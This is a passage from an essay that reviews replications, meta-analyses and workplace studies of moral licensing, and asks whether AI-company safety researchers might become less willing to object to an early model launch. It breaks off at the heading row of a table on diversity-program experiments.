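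Many Labs 3 repeated Monin and Miller's first study, in which people judged statements about "most women" or "some women" before considering the cement job. It is by far the largest replication, with 3,134 participants, and it found licensing. But the effect was about 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.87 among the men in the original, and it was similar for men and women. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen person with the licence would show a stronger preference for a man than a randomly chosen person without it about 54 times in 100.

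Both figures compare the "most" group with the "some" group, which is not a neutral control. Comparing the "most" group with the men who had read no statements would have given a smaller effect in the original, and the same may be true of the replication.

Urban, Bahník and Kohlová tried three times to replicate Mazar and Zhong's finding about green shopping, with 1,274 participants in all. Some of the attempts were very close copies of the original study. Participants who had bought green products were no more likely to cheat. The same researchers then replicated a study in which people who had done something for the environment became less willing to do more. They preregistered this replication, meaning they publicly recorded their plan in advance, and found no evidence of the effect. They reported the result in *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain*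 (2021).

Giurge, Lin and Effron tested moral credentials in the 2020 Democratic presidential primary. They asked whether Democrats who endorsed a woman over male candidates would then favor men for a stereotypically masculine job. Xiao and colleagues report that the experiment found no evidence of this. Effron was on the team that reported in 2009 that people who had a chance to endorse Barack Obama then favored a white job applicant. The new experiment involved a different election and a different prejudice, so it does not show that the Obama result was wrong, but it does mean that one of the psychologists who developed the theory could not extend it to a closely parallel case.

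### The registered report

The replication by Xiao and colleagues was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected data. This guards against publication bias because acceptance does not depend on the result. The researchers repeated Monin and Miller's second study, in which choosing a female or Black star applicant was supposed to license a preference for a man or a white person for a second job. After exclusions by rules fixed in advance, the sample was 932 American adults who took part online. Their average age was 41, while the original participants were Princeton undergraduates. About 81% chose the star applicant, almost the same share as in the original.

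The effect across both jobs was 0.44 in the original study. In the replication, it was 0.08 for the police job, with a confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.30, and −0.38 for the cement job. The negative effect is moral consistency, meaning that people who had been able to hire a woman then showed a weaker preference for a man. They averaged about 4.7 on the seven-point scale, against 5.1 in the control group, after the researchers excluded the few who preferred a woman.

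Xiao and colleagues also added groups whose credential did not match the second question, such as people who could hire a Black man and then answered the question about the cement job. These groups did not differ reliably from the control group either.

The police job result does not rule out a small licensing effect, because about 150 people per group are too few to do so. The cement job result is harder to reconcile with the theory, because it is statistically clear and in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. A search in December 2026 found no later direct replication of a licensing experiment.

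### A random sample of the literature

Famous experiments may not be typical, because replicators pick them for being influential or looking doubtful, so a run of failed replications might be weak evidence about the hundreds of other studies. Donnelly and colleagues dealt with this by drawing studies at random.

They began with 224 articles that were in the 2015 meta-analysis or a 2016 review, or had cited that meta-analysis. Two people read each article and kept the experiments that tried to induce licensing and could run online. That left about 110 studies from 53 papers. The team put the papers in random order and assigned them to 22 doctoral students in a seminar on open science. If a paper had several suitable studies, they picked one at random.

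Each student asked the original researchers for any materials that were not public, recorded the methods and analyses in advance, and recruited 2.5 times as many people as the original study. A second student checked the work. The team reran one study about holiday gifts at the same time of year as the original. They left another study out of the totals because its materials no longer meant the same thing to participants. When the prediction for a study was licensing in one condition and something else in another, they counted two findings, for a total of 25.

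| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Moral consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8% is two findings, one of them only marginally significant. The other concerned people who reported their income dishonestly. Even if licensing did not exist, chance would produce a significant licensing result in about one of every 40 tests, so one clear success in 25 is weak evidence. The five findings of consistency are well above what chance would produce, and all of them concerned charitable giving or the environment.

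The replications found smaller effects than the original studies in 80% of cases. The effects pointed in the same direction in 64% of cases, but chance alone would often produce at least that much agreement.

A replication can also miss a real effect, and using 2.5 times the original sample does not guarantee enough people to detect a small one. Earlier licensing experiments averaged about 131 people, by one estimate that Xiao and colleagues cite. If the audited studies were typical, each replication would have had about 160 people per group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31 but only about a 27% chance of detecting one of 0.15. A single null result in the audit is therefore weak evidence against a small effect, but the results together are stronger evidence. If licensing had an effect of 0.15 in all 25 settings, about six or seven replications should have detected it,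 and only one clearly did. This rough calculation suggests that, at least online, the average effect is smaller than 0.15 or licensing appears in only a few situations.

What counted as a good deed varied widely across the studies. In one, Christians prayed before deciding on a donation, and in another, people learned whether lottery money had come from a state agency or a casino. The later acts ranged from buying a treat to failing to identify a white suspect. A defender of moral licensing could say that some of these studies have little to do with the idea as Monin and Miller understood it, and that the audit shows only that psychologists have stretched the term too far. Donnelly and colleagues partly agree, and recommend that researchers establish one reliable demonstration before extending the idea further.

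The students presented the audit as slides in 2024, and no paper or preprint seems to have followed, so other researchers cannot yet check the individual replications properly. The overall pattern is still hard to dismiss, because they fixed their methods beforehand and did not choose which studies to repeat.

### How do defenders reply?

Rotella and colleagues argue that licensing appears mainly when other people are watching, which would explain why many online studies failed to replicate it. All the replications in the audit ran online, as did the registered report and the largest of the three attempts from 2014.

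The laboratory evidence is not decisive. The first two attempts in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* took place in person and found no effect, but they compared groups of only about 35 and 49 people, so they had at best a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 0.31. In *No evidence of moral licensing in a laboratory bribe-taking task*, Bahník and Vranka (2022) found no sign that people who had turned down a bribe, perhaps only because it was too small, then felt freer to take one. Their task was new, so the study tests the theory but does not repeat an earlier experiment.

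The lack of an audience also doesn't fully explain the registered report. It could explain either no effect or consistency, but Xiao and colleagues found no effect for one job and consistency for the other, using the same procedure. If Rotella and colleagues are right, licensing is also narrower than Monin and Miller thought, since they claimed that credentials worked even when nobody else knew of the good deed. Licensing would then be unlikely in a safety researcher thinking privately about whether to stay at the company, and more likely in one speaking in a meeting.

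Another reply is that the materials are out of date. Donnelly and colleagues accept that people may read racial attitude statements from 2011 differently a decade later. Americans may also have become less prejudiced, which would leave less prejudice for a licence to release. But the control group in the registered report preferred a man for the cement job more strongly than the original control group did, at about 5.1 compared with 4.5.

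A reviewer of that report suggested a more plausible version. In 2001, students may have felt that they were choosing the best applicant despite her sex. Participants in the 2020s may have felt that they were choosing her because of it, which many Americans now consider unfair. They might then have made a point of treating men and women equally in the next question, which would explain the reversal. Xiao and colleagues had no data to test this. If it is correct, an act can license people only if they regard it as good. Most safety staff presumably see their work as good, so it might still license something. Researchers would also need to run new tests before applying the original results to new situations.

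It is also possible that the good deeds in these experiments are too slight to make anyone feel moral. When Xiao and colleagues asked their participants directly, those who had seen the Black star applicant said that hiring him suggested less racism than hiring one of the others. But they may not have thought of this on their own while typing an applicant's name into a box. If so, the original result may have been luck, since it came from nearly the same task.

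Blanken and colleagues cited evidence from outside the laboratory, a 2014 study by Hofmann and three other psychologists of the moral and immoral acts of 1,252 people in everyday life. People who had done something good were more likely to do something bad later the same day. The study avoided artificial tasks, but it didn't assign good deeds at random. Someone who has a busy day among other people has more chances to do both good and bad things, whether or not one leads to the other.

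No experiment, successful or failed, has tested a good deed nearly as large as safety work at an AI company. The failed replications therefore leave open the possibility that large deeds license more than small ones, but that possibility has no direct experimental support.

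## When does a good deed lead to worse conduct, and when to better?

If good deeds made people behave worse in some situations and better in others, a pooled average near zero would hide both effects. Psychologists have therefore looked for moderators, features of a situation that change the size or direction of an effect. In recent analyses, Rotella and colleagues found licensing mainly when other people could see what participants did, and Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, found it only when the second act was bad.

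### The effect of being watched

Rotella and colleagues collected 155 effects from 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. Two coders sorted the experiments by how much other people could see. If participants were alone or online, the coders counted them as unobserved. If they sat in a shared laboratory or classroom, the coders put them in a middle group. They counted participants as explicitly observed if they answered directly to an experimenter or knew that others would see their answers. For 35 studies there was too little information to decide. The others gave these averages, where positive numbers mean licensing:

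| Who could see the participants' choices | Effects | People | Average before correction for publication bias | Average after correction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 (−0.08 to 0.00) |
| Others were present but not watching | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.05) |
| Participants knew that others saw | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 (0.00 to 0.79) |

To correct for publication bias, the team averaged the results of 36 statistical models that made different assumptions about whether licensing exists, whether it varies between experiments and how publication bias works. They gave more weight to the models that fit the data better. The data from observed participants were about nine times as likely if licensing exists as if it does not, while the data from unobserved participants were about nine times as likely if it does not exist.

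The effect of observation is less well established than these figures make it look, because the 11 effects in the observed group come from only 546 people, or about 25 in each half of a typical comparison. With so few people, a result has to reach about 0.57 to be statistically significant, so selective publication could by itself produce roughly the uncorrected average of 0.65. The corrected interval also reaches zero, because the models with no effect still had a combined probability of 10%. When the team tried six other sets of starting assumptions, the estimate ranged from 0.22 to 0.47, and in one of the six the evidence leaned slightly against licensing. In the team's favor, the 11 effects agree with each other fairly well. If the true effect is 0.51, a fair test needs only about 62 people per group to have an 80% chance of finding it.

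Another weakness is that the original experimenters mostly did not set out to vary observation. The observed experiments may differ from the others in ways that nobody recorded, so the comparison cannot show that being watched causes licensing. Rotella and colleagues did check whether the difference was really between laboratory and online experiments. Before correction for publication bias, the average was 0.30 in person and 0.09 online. Once they accounted for explicit observation, the setting no longer made a reliable difference.

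Ferguson and colleagues describe two experiments that did vary the audience, with conflicting results. Kristofferson and colleagues (2014) found licensing only when both the good deed and the later choice were public, and consistency when the good deed was private. Greene and Low (2014) found licensing only when the later act was private. The results might differ because Greene and Low's participants were considering imagined wrongs, though nobody seems to have tested this. A person with a good public record can perhaps refuse a request for help in front of others without much harm to their reputation, but would still rather cheat unseen.

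If reputation drives licensing, it should also matter whether the same people see both acts. Ferguson and colleagues compared 138 effects from experiments with a single audience to 28 from experiments where the two acts seemed to have separate audiences. The average effect was 0.04 with a single audience and −0.09 with separate audiences, a difference that could easily be chance. This is a weak test of the reputation account, since many participants in the single-audience group were probably alone at a computer.

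The observers in the meeting about the April start already know the researcher, unlike those in most of the experiments. Rotella and colleagues note that licensing may work differently among people who know each other, and cite one experiment that found licensing among friends. A 2020 theoretical paper by Lasarov and Hoffmann, which Ferguson and colleagues discuss, predicts licensing when people are observed by their own group, because they expect that group to excuse them. On that view, the researcher would feel freer to stay quiet in front of the safety team than in front of a visiting regulator.

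### Doing wrong and doing less good

Earlier analysts had mostly pooled experiments whose designers expected licensing. Ferguson and colleagues included any experiment that compared people who did, recalled or imagined something good with a control group that had not, whatever the designers expected. They also included experiments on the foot-in-the-door effect if both requests were for something good. For example, Foss and Dempsey found in 1979 that people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were then more likely to sign up to give blood than people who had not been asked to promote it.

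The 217 effects, from 31,242 people, averaged 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the effects varied widely, and after the team allowed for overlap between the moderators, two still mattered: whether the second act was good or bad, and whether the experiment used the foot-in-the-door method.

In 67 comparisons, experimenters measured a bad act, such as cheating or discriminating in a hiring choice. The average effect was 0.25, meaning that people who had done something good behaved worse. In 37 foot-in-the-door comparisons, the average was −0.44, meaning that people who had agreed to a small good request were more willing to agree to a larger one. The other 109 comparisons measured good acts outside the foot-in-the-door method, such as giving to charity. Their average was 0.03, so people who had done something good were no less likely to do something else good.

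The licensing result is weaker than the foot-in-the-door result. When the team corrected the licensing effect of 0.25 for missing unpublished studies, one method gave 0.004 and another gave −0.04. They recommend treating these figures as a sign that the true effect is smaller than 0.25, not as estimates of its size. The same corrections barely changed the foot-in-the-door result, although the team could not rule out that it is too large. Many of the foot-in-the-door studies date from the 1970s and 1980s, and unpublished results from that time are hard to find.

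The audit by Donnelly and colleagues fits this pattern. Its consistency findings all concerned doing good, and the two licensing findings that at least partly replicated both concerned wrongdoing.

Ferguson and colleagues speculate that bad acts may be different because of temptation. Cheating brings a gain, while refusing to donate only avoids a loss. People who are tempted have more reason to look for an excuse, and a past good deed can provide one. If they are right, licensing should be strongest among safety staff who stand to gain most from acceleration, such as those with large shareholdings.

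How these experiments apply to AI companies depends largely on whether accepting acceleration means doing something bad or failing to do something good. Suppose the team's head asks the researcher to sign a statement that last year's tests are good enough for the new model, and the researcher knows they are not. Signing would be wrong in much the same sense as cheating, so the relevant average is 0.25, though there are doubts about that figure. Saying nothing in the March meeting is more like failing to donate, since the researcher does less good than they could have, and the relevant average is 0.03. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect licensing in the case that critics of safety work most often worry about, in which staff speak up less.

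The foot-in-the-door results suggest that speaking up could even become easier with practice. If the researcher agrees to write a one-page note about the missing tests, they may later be more willing to object in front of the whole company. But the experimenters measured both acts in one session, and the larger request was usually for some kind of help. Nobody has tested whether the effect extends to objections that annoy one's employer.

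In a second analysis, of 132 comparisons with 14,443 people, Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable tendency for one bad act to lead to another. People who had done something bad were more likely to do something good afterwards, with an average effect of 0.27. So there is little experimental support for the idea that a safety researcher who goes along with one early start will, for that reason alone, go along with the next.

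### Two moderators that the theories need

In theory, moral credentials license a later act only if it is ambiguous and in the same area as the good deed. Moral credits license a later act unless it is plainly wrong and in the same area, which would make the person look like a hypocrite.

Rotella and colleagues had coders rate the ambiguity of each act on a four-point scale. The coders gave cheating for more money the lowest rating and choosing a white applicant over an equally qualified Black one the highest. The average licensing effect was 0.18 for the least ambiguous acts and 0.27 for the most ambiguous, a difference that could be due to chance. Rotella and colleagues note that participants may have seen the acts differently from the coders.

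Ferguson and colleagues treated failing to do good as more ambiguous than doing wrong, because people tend to judge omissions more leniently. Credentials should then have worked best when people could fail to do good in the same area as their earlier deed. Instead, the average effect was −0.16, meaning that people tended to act consistently with that deed. When the team reclassified the bad acts by whether they had an innocent explanation, the average shrank to −0.06, which is not reliably different from zero. The credits account fit the results no better. Under the original classification, licensing appeared where that account says fear of hypocrisy should prevent it, and under the revised one there was no clear effect in either situation. An outsider cannot use either theory in its present form to predict when licensing will occur.

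It also seems to matter little whether the two acts fall in the same area. Rotella and colleagues found average effects of 0.17 for acts in the same area and 0.23 for acts in different ones. Safety work and acceleration share an area, so the null result from 1,765 people in *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain* is more relevant to them than most findings.

Rotella and colleagues also found regional differences, with average effects of 0.26 in North America, 0.15 in continental Europe and −0.36 in Asia. The team warns against reading these differences as cultural, because the Asian figure comes from only seven effects and researchers in one region often share methods. These differences don't justify predicting that safety staff in, say, San Francisco and Beijing will behave differently.

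### How people think about the good deed

Other moderators concern what the good deed means to the person who did it. In *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), Mullen and Monin grouped the moderators under five themes: ambiguity, how abstractly people think about the deed, whether they see it as progress towards a goal or as commitment to it, how far they identify with it, and whether they reflect on their values. They concluded that people tend towards consistency when they think abstractly about how a deed connects to their values, and towards licensing when they think concretely about what they have accomplished. But a good deed does not license a second act that blatantly threatens an identity they cherish.

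**Cost.** Gneezy, Imas and colleagues (2012) argued in *Paying to Be Nice* that people who do a costly good deed come to see themselves as generous, and so go on to act generously. People learn little about themselves from a free good deed, and it may even license worse behavior. The researchers ran a laboratory experiment and a large field experiment. *The dark side of donating* (2015) describes the field experiment, in which visitors to an amusement park could buy a photograph of themselves. For some, half the price went to charity. Those who bought the photograph on these terms were then more likely than buyers of an ordinary photograph to buy presents for others rather than things for themselves.

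One weakness of this comparison is that visitors chose whether to buy, so the charity offer may have attracted more generous people. Buying the photograph would then have revealed their generosity without increasing it.

The evidence from other experiments on cost is mixed. Ferguson and colleagues treated real deeds as costlier than imagined ones. Real deeds led to consistency (−0.16) and imagined ones to licensing (0.17), as the theory predicts, but many of the experiments with real deeds were foot-in-the-door studies, and the difference was no longer reliable once the team accounted for that. Rotella and colleagues left out foot-in-the-door studies and found averages of 0.26 for real deeds and 0.24 for imagined ones, which gives no sign that cost prevents licensing. However, whether a deed is real or imagined is only a rough measure of its cost, since some real deeds take a few seconds.

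*The dark side of donating* also reports a survey of 261 people in two Dutch cities during a Christmas radio appeal for the Red Cross. Donors to the appeal expressed weaker intentions to act in environmentally friendly ways than non-donors, by about a third of a standard deviation after adjustments. Yet people who gave to charity more often in general expressed stronger intentions. The survey cannot show that either kind of giving caused these differences, because people chose whether to donate and the gap between donors and non-donors partly depends on statistical adjustment for how environmentally minded they were. It therefore cannot establish that a single donation licenses worse conduct while a habit of giving does the opposite, which would be reassuring about people who do good for a living.

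**Progress and commitment.** Susewind and Hoelzl (2014) found that people tended towards licensing when they thought about their progress towards a moral goal, and towards consistency when they thought about their commitment to it. In a related experiment, Mann and Kawakami told some participants that they were making progress towards becoming less prejudiced, and these participants then sat farther from a Black person. Nobody seems to have published a direct retest of either finding. The audit by Donnelly and colleagues covered only experiments that could run online, so it left out the seating experiment.

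A researcher could see the same year of safety work as progress or as commitment. On this theory, a researcher who thinks, "We built forty tests, and a year ago we had none," sees progress and finds it easier to relax, while one who thinks, "I am here because somebody has to make sure the tests exist before the model does," sees commitment and finds the April start harder to accept.

**Concrete and abstract thinking.** Conway and Peetz (2012), in *When does feeling moral actually make you a better person?*, asked people to recall moral or immoral actions, either concretely or abstractly, and then measured their willingness to donate real money to charity. Concrete memories led people to compensate, so those who recalled good actions were less willing to give than those who recalled bad ones. Abstract memories had the opposite effect. The paper also found that recalling recent deeds had an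 effect similar to concrete recall, while recalling distant deeds had an effect similar to abstract recall.

This moderator has fared worst in replications. *Failure to replicate moral licensing and moral cleansing in an online experiment* (Rotella and Barclay, 2020) did not reproduce the licensing half of the result. According to Ferguson and colleagues, people in that study who recalled a good deed gave more than those who recalled a bad deed or something neutral. Martuza and Kim ran a registered replication in 2024. According to FORRT's *When Does Feeling Moral Actually Make You a Better Person?*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, they found that people acted consistently with what they had recalled and showed no sign of compensating for it.

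Effron and Conway proposed that the moderators come down to whether the good deed makes people think of morality as part of who they are, in which case they stay consistent. When Ferguson and colleagues classified the experiments on this basis, the average effect was −0.06 when the task drew attention to identity, values or long-term commitment, and 0.04 when it drew attention to the deed itself. Both figures are close to zero and the difference is not reliable. The result was the same when the team counted only experiments with explicit instructions about how to think.

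Experiments that ask people to describe themselves as moral have also had conflicting results. Sachdeva and colleagues found licensing, Aquino and colleagues found that people behaved more generously afterwards, and the replications found no effect. If identity decided whether a good deed leads to licensing or consistency, the same kind of task should not produce such different results.

One reason so many moderators look promising once and then fail is that testing them takes large samples. To show that a moderator switches licensing off, an experimenter has to compare people with and without a good deed under each of two conditions, and then compare the two differences. Chance affects this result more than it affects a single difference, so each group has to be twice as large. There are also twice as many groups, so the experiment needs four times as many people as a test of licensing alone.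 Detecting a licensing effect of 0.31 in one condition and none in the other takes about 1,330 people. For an effect of 0.15, it takes about 5,700. The median comparison in the analysis by Ferguson and colleagues had 84 people.

Mullen and Monin also found that many experiments lacked a neutral control. Many proposed moderators made a significant difference, but they found almost no single study that showed both significant consistency in one condition and significant licensing or compensation in the other.

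### What the moderators predict for safety staff

Safety work has almost every feature on these lists, and they do not all lead to the same prediction. The table combines these features with the kinds of later act. All of its predictions are inferences from experiments on people who don't do safety work.

| Feature | Predicted direction | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The work is costly, in effort and in other jobs turned down | Consistency | Weak. Gneezy and colleagues found it, but there is no reliable difference between real and imagined deeds across experiments |
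| The work lasts for years | Consistency if it feels like commitment, licensing if it feels like progress | Very weak. The experiment on progress and commitment has no known retest |
| The work is part of the person's identity | Consistency | Weak. Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable difference |
| The work is tied to values the person has stated | Consistency | Weak. Retests of the closest experiment, on abstract thinking, found consistency but not the contrast with concrete thinking |
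| Colleagues see the work | Licensing | Weak to moderate. The effect is large, but comes from 546 people |
| The later act is helping with something wrong | Licensing | Weak. The average of 0.25 falls to about zero after correction |
| The later act is speaking up less | Little or no effect | Moderate. The average across 109 comparisons is 0.03 |
| The later act is a larger version of an earlier objection | Consistency | Moderate for requests for help, untested for objections |

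Counting the rows in the table won't show whether a good deed will lead to better or worse conduct, because the features do not carry equal weight. Nobody knows how they combine either, since experimenters usually vary one at a time. Rotella and colleagues say there are too few studies to test whether, for example, observation matters more for demanding deeds than for easy ones. Being watched could outweigh several small effects in the other direction if its effect is as strong as they estimate. But if that estimate is mostly the result of small samples, hardly anything in the table can be used to predict licensing with much confidence.

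Some of the features are also harder to judge than they seem. A safety job at a frontier company takes years of effort, but it also brings a salary, interesting problems and the respect of colleagues. Someone who took a large pay cut to do it has made a sacrifice, which predicts further good conduct. That prediction doesn't clearly apply to a colleague who does the same work but made no such sacrifice, because they would have earned less elsewhere.

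Duration is hard to judge for a different reason: Ferguson and colleagues left out experiments in which the second act took place in a later session, because participants might do other good or bad things in between. The remaining experiments show at most how one good deed affects the next choice within the hour. The exclusion is sensible for an experiment, but a safety researcher's year of tests consists largely of what happens in between, including small compromises, successful objections, weeks with nothing morally significant and days when the work seems pointless.

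Identity raises the most difficult problem, because its effect depends on what the person identifies with. In an experiment, the experimenter decides which second act counts as consistent, such as helping a charity again after helping it once. A safety researcher may see themselves as the person who warns others about danger, and consistency would then lead them to object to the April start. But they may equally see themselves as the person who makes the company's models safe, whatever the schedule. Going back to the tests without objecting would then be consistent, and a strong moral identity would make that silence more likely.

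## Has licensing been found in workplaces?

Most licensing experiments last less than an hour and involve strangers, but a safety researcher decides whether to object in front of colleagues and a manager, after months in the job. The few studies of doctors, office workers, professors and companies come closer to this situation. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* (Bouzzine and Lueg, 2022) reviewed research on whether companies' good works lead to misconduct and found only a few studies that had tested licensing as the explanation.

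In some workplace studies, people did the good deed themselves. In others, their colleagues or their employer did it, so any licensing is vicarious.

### Doctors who feel they have earned it

Drug and device companies give doctors gifts, and many doctors see nothing wrong with accepting them. Sah and Loewenstein (2010), in *Because I'm Worth It*, tested whether one reason is that doctors feel they earned the gifts by what they went through in training. They surveyed 301 American doctors in training, 90 at a children's hospital in Pittsburgh and 211 in family medicine across 26 states. To hide the survey's purpose, they described it as being about quality of life and values. In ten of the questions, the doctors rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was to take gifts and similar benefits from industry.

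A computer randomly assigned each doctor to one of three versions of the survey. The control group of 60 answered the gift questions before any questions about hardship. Another 120 doctors first answered six questions about things like their hours, sleep, salary and debt. The other 121 answered the same six questions and then said whether they agreed that stagnant salaries and rising debt justify taking gifts, a view that Sah and Loewenstein attributed to "some physicians".

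The control group found gifts least acceptable, with an average rating of 2.86. The doctors who had thought about their hardships averaged 3.13, and those who had also read the excuse averaged 3.44. Based on the test statistics, these averages are about 0.4 and 0.8 standard deviations above the control group's. Most doctors rejected the excuse. Only 37.5% accepted it, even though Sah and Loewenstein counted those who neither agreed nor disagreed as agreeing. Yet ratings differed most across the three groups among the doctors who rejected it. Those who accepted it found gifts fairly acceptable in all three groups.

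The effect of the hardship questions alone is the less certain of the two effects. At the children's hospital, they raised the average by only 0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.49, so the result depends on the family doctors. Nobody knows how many family doctors received the invitation, because the directors of their training programs were supposed to forward it. The doctors also rated gifts in the abstract rather than deciding whether to take one. There is no known retest.

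The control group was neutral, but long hours and debt are hardships rather than good deeds. Sah and Loewenstein explain the result by entitlement, the feeling of being owed something. Entitlement is related to moral credits, but a doctor can feel entitled to a gift without having done anything good. A safety researcher might feel something similar about the April start: "I have given this problem my evenings for a year, so I don't have to start another argument about dates." If the result holds outside medicine, a company's excuses could influence even staff who find them unconvincing.

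### Helpful employees who misbehave

Organizational psychologists use the term citizenship behavior for helpful acts beyond what a job requires, such as taking on some of an overloaded colleague's work. Klotz and Bolino (2013), in *Citizenship and Counterproductive Work Behavior*, proposed moral licensing as a reason why employees who do such things often also misbehave. Their article is theoretical, and they acknowledge that, in general, employees who help more misbehave less, which seems to count against the idea.

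That fact is compatible with licensing. A considerate person may misbehave less than their colleagues overall and still behave a little worse than usual just after doing something good. To detect this, a psychologist has to follow the same people over time. *When good leaders break bad*, the abstract of a research talk, describes a study that followed leaders over consecutive days and found that their abusive behavior tended to increase the day after they behaved more ethically. The talk offered two explanations, licensing and exhaustion. A manager who spends Monday patiently settling a dispute may snap at someone on Tuesday out of tiredness, and a safety researcher who argued hard in February might be silent in March for the same reason.

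Yam, Klotz and colleagues (2017) argued in *From Good Soldiers to Psychologically Entitled* that employees who feel compelled to help come to feel entitled, and that this feeling works as a moral credential. Fradera (2017) describes their three studies in *Pressuring employees to be do-gooders can backfire badly*. In the first, managers rated how much 345 employees in industries such as banking and manufacturing helped out. The employees reported why they helped and whether they had done things like steal supplies or make fun of a coworker. Those who helped more because of pressure also admitted to more misconduct. A second survey, of 180 Americans and their managers, found the same pattern. Employees who helped under pressure also behaved worse outside work, for example by swearing at someone.

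Fradera takes the misconduct outside work as evidence that these employees were not just taking revenge on their employer. But an irritable person might feel pressured by their boss, steal stationery and swear at strangers without any of these causing the others. The surveys cannot rule this out, because the researchers did not assign employees to help or not to help.

In the third study, an experiment, people recalled a good deed, rated how far others had forced it on them, and then marked their own maths test. Those who recalled a forced good deed were more likely to cheat. The experiment compared forced good deeds with freely chosen ones, so it cannot show whether choosing to do good licenses bad behaviour. People may simply have cheated because they resented being forced.

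The difference matters for AI companies because most safety researchers presumably chose the work. By this account, they have less of a licence than an engineer assigned to a safety project against their wishes. A company that made every engineer spend a month on safety testing might therefore create more licensing than one that used only volunteers for it, though no study has tested this.

In *From helping hands to harmful acts*, Loi, Kuhn and colleagues studied volunteering, which employees more often do by choice. In two surveys of full-time employees, each conducted at several points in time, they linked volunteering to moral credits and moral credentials, those to entitlement, and entitlement to misconduct at work. Surveying people repeatedly helps show which came first, but it does not replace random assignment, because people who volunteer differ from people who don't in many other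 ways.

### People whose job is morality

Helping a colleague is a small part of most jobs, while a safety researcher's whole job is meant to do good. Ethics professors are a closer comparison, because their job is to think about right and wrong.

In 2014, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust reported a survey of more than 500 American professors. They compared ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other departments. They asked about both opinions and behavior on matters such as eating meat, giving to charity, donating blood, voting and answering students' emails, and checked some answers against other evidence, such as voting records.

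Overall, the ethicists behaved no better than the others, though they held stricter views on some matters. For example, 60% of them thought regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet the groups did not differ detectably in whether they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal.

In a study published in 2019, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on most matters. The exception was meat, on which they held stricter views and reported acting accordingly. The main result has therefore held up better than most licensing experiments, but it comes from surveys, which cannot show causation.

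The result is not evidence of licensing, because ethicists behaved about the same as the comparison group rather than worse. It doesn't rule licensing out either, because people who become ethicists may care more about morality to begin with, and licensing may bring their behavior down to the average. It is equally possible that studying ethics has no effect on conduct. Schwitzgebel favors another explanation, that most people aim to be about as good as the people around them.

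If that applies to AI companies, a safety researcher would think worse of the April start than an engineer does but object no more often, because hardly any of their colleagues object. This gap between opinion and conduct would look like licensing to an outsider, but it would come from the researcher judging their own conduct by what colleagues do.

Ethics professors also may not feel that their work is a good deed, since teaching a class on famine doesn't feed anyone. A safety researcher who has built forty tests can point to a concrete contribution.

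### When colleagues or the employer do the good deed

People can also feel licensed by good deeds they had no part in. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Good Citizens Enable Bad Leaders* gives the example of an employee who spends an afternoon browsing the web because a colleague worked all weekend to meet the team's deadline.

The main evidence for vicarious licensing comes from five experiments that the psychologist Maryam Kouchaki published in 2011. In one, people who learned that their group was more moral than similar groups were more willing to describe a job as better suited to white people than to African Americans. In another, people who learned that members of their group had picked a Hispanic applicant in an earlier task then gave a Hispanic applicant lower ratings for a job that people stereotypically associate with white workers. A further experiment suggested that the group's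 good deeds had this effect by making people think of themselves as more moral.

The licensing effect depended on how strongly people identified with the group. In one experiment, those who identified with it more strongly expressed more prejudice after learning of its good deeds. In the last experiment, Kouchaki varied how strongly people identified with the group, so the result did not depend only on existing differences between them.

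These experiments used hiring questions much like Monin and Miller's, which have done poorly in large retests. Vicarious licensing has no comparable retest, and Kuper and Bott's corrected averages do not cover it.

The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni ran the largest workplace experiment, described in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*. They hired people online for short jobs without telling them they were in an experiment. The work was simple transcription, and workers received 10% of their pay in advance, according to Quartz's *employees at socially conscious companies are more likely to lie*. Some workers could therefore take the advance and do nothing, or misreport what they had done. For some workers, the job came with a donation to charity, while a control group had none.

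In the 2017 working paper, which covered more than 3,000 workers, 20% more workers misbehaved when there was a donation. The 2021 version, *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, covered more than 1,500 workers and put the increase at 24%. Both increases are relative, so if 20 in 100 workers had cheated without a donation, a 24% increase would mean about 25 in 100 cheated with one.

List and Momeni made the donation in the company's name for some workers and in the worker's own name for others. Bouzzine and Lueg report that the effect was especially strong when the donation was in the worker's name. This fits the idea that people need some ownership of a good deed for it to license them. It also suggests that most of the effect came from something closer to ordinary licensing, and that an employer's good deeds license its staff less than their own do.

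The experiment's strengths are its neutral control group, random assignment, real pay, real misconduct, and workers who behaved naturally because they thought it was an ordinary job. Its main weakness is that it allows other explanations. A worker might conclude that a company with money for charity can afford a small loss, or resent that the money did not go into wages. There is no known direct retest.

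Even if licensing explains the result, the workers wronged their employer, whereas the worry about AI companies is that staff go along with theirs. A safety researcher who behaved like these workers would do less testing and overstate how much they had done, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they would become less critical of the company's plans. The workers were also strangers on a short job, with no career, friendships or reputation at stake.

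### Programs that make complaints look weaker

*Presumed Fair* (Kaiser, Major and colleagues, 2013) is closer to that worry because it deals with how people judge a company that has a program for doing good. It reports six experiments on what the researchers call diversity structures, such as a diversity policy, a training course or an award. They expected such programs to make white people, and men, think that a company treated minorities and women fairly even when the evidence pointed the other way.

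In the first experiment, 245 white Americans read about an invented investment company. Some saw its diversity statement and others saw a similarly worded mission statement. Some also learned that 28% of white employees and 10% of minority employees had been promoted, others that the rates were equal, and the rest saw no promotion figures. People who had seen the diversity statement rated the company's treatment of minorities as fairer (4.63 versus 4.33 on a seven-point scale, an effect size of 0.21).

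The other experiments measured how people responded to complaints:

| Experiment | Participants | Program, and what the control group saw instead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
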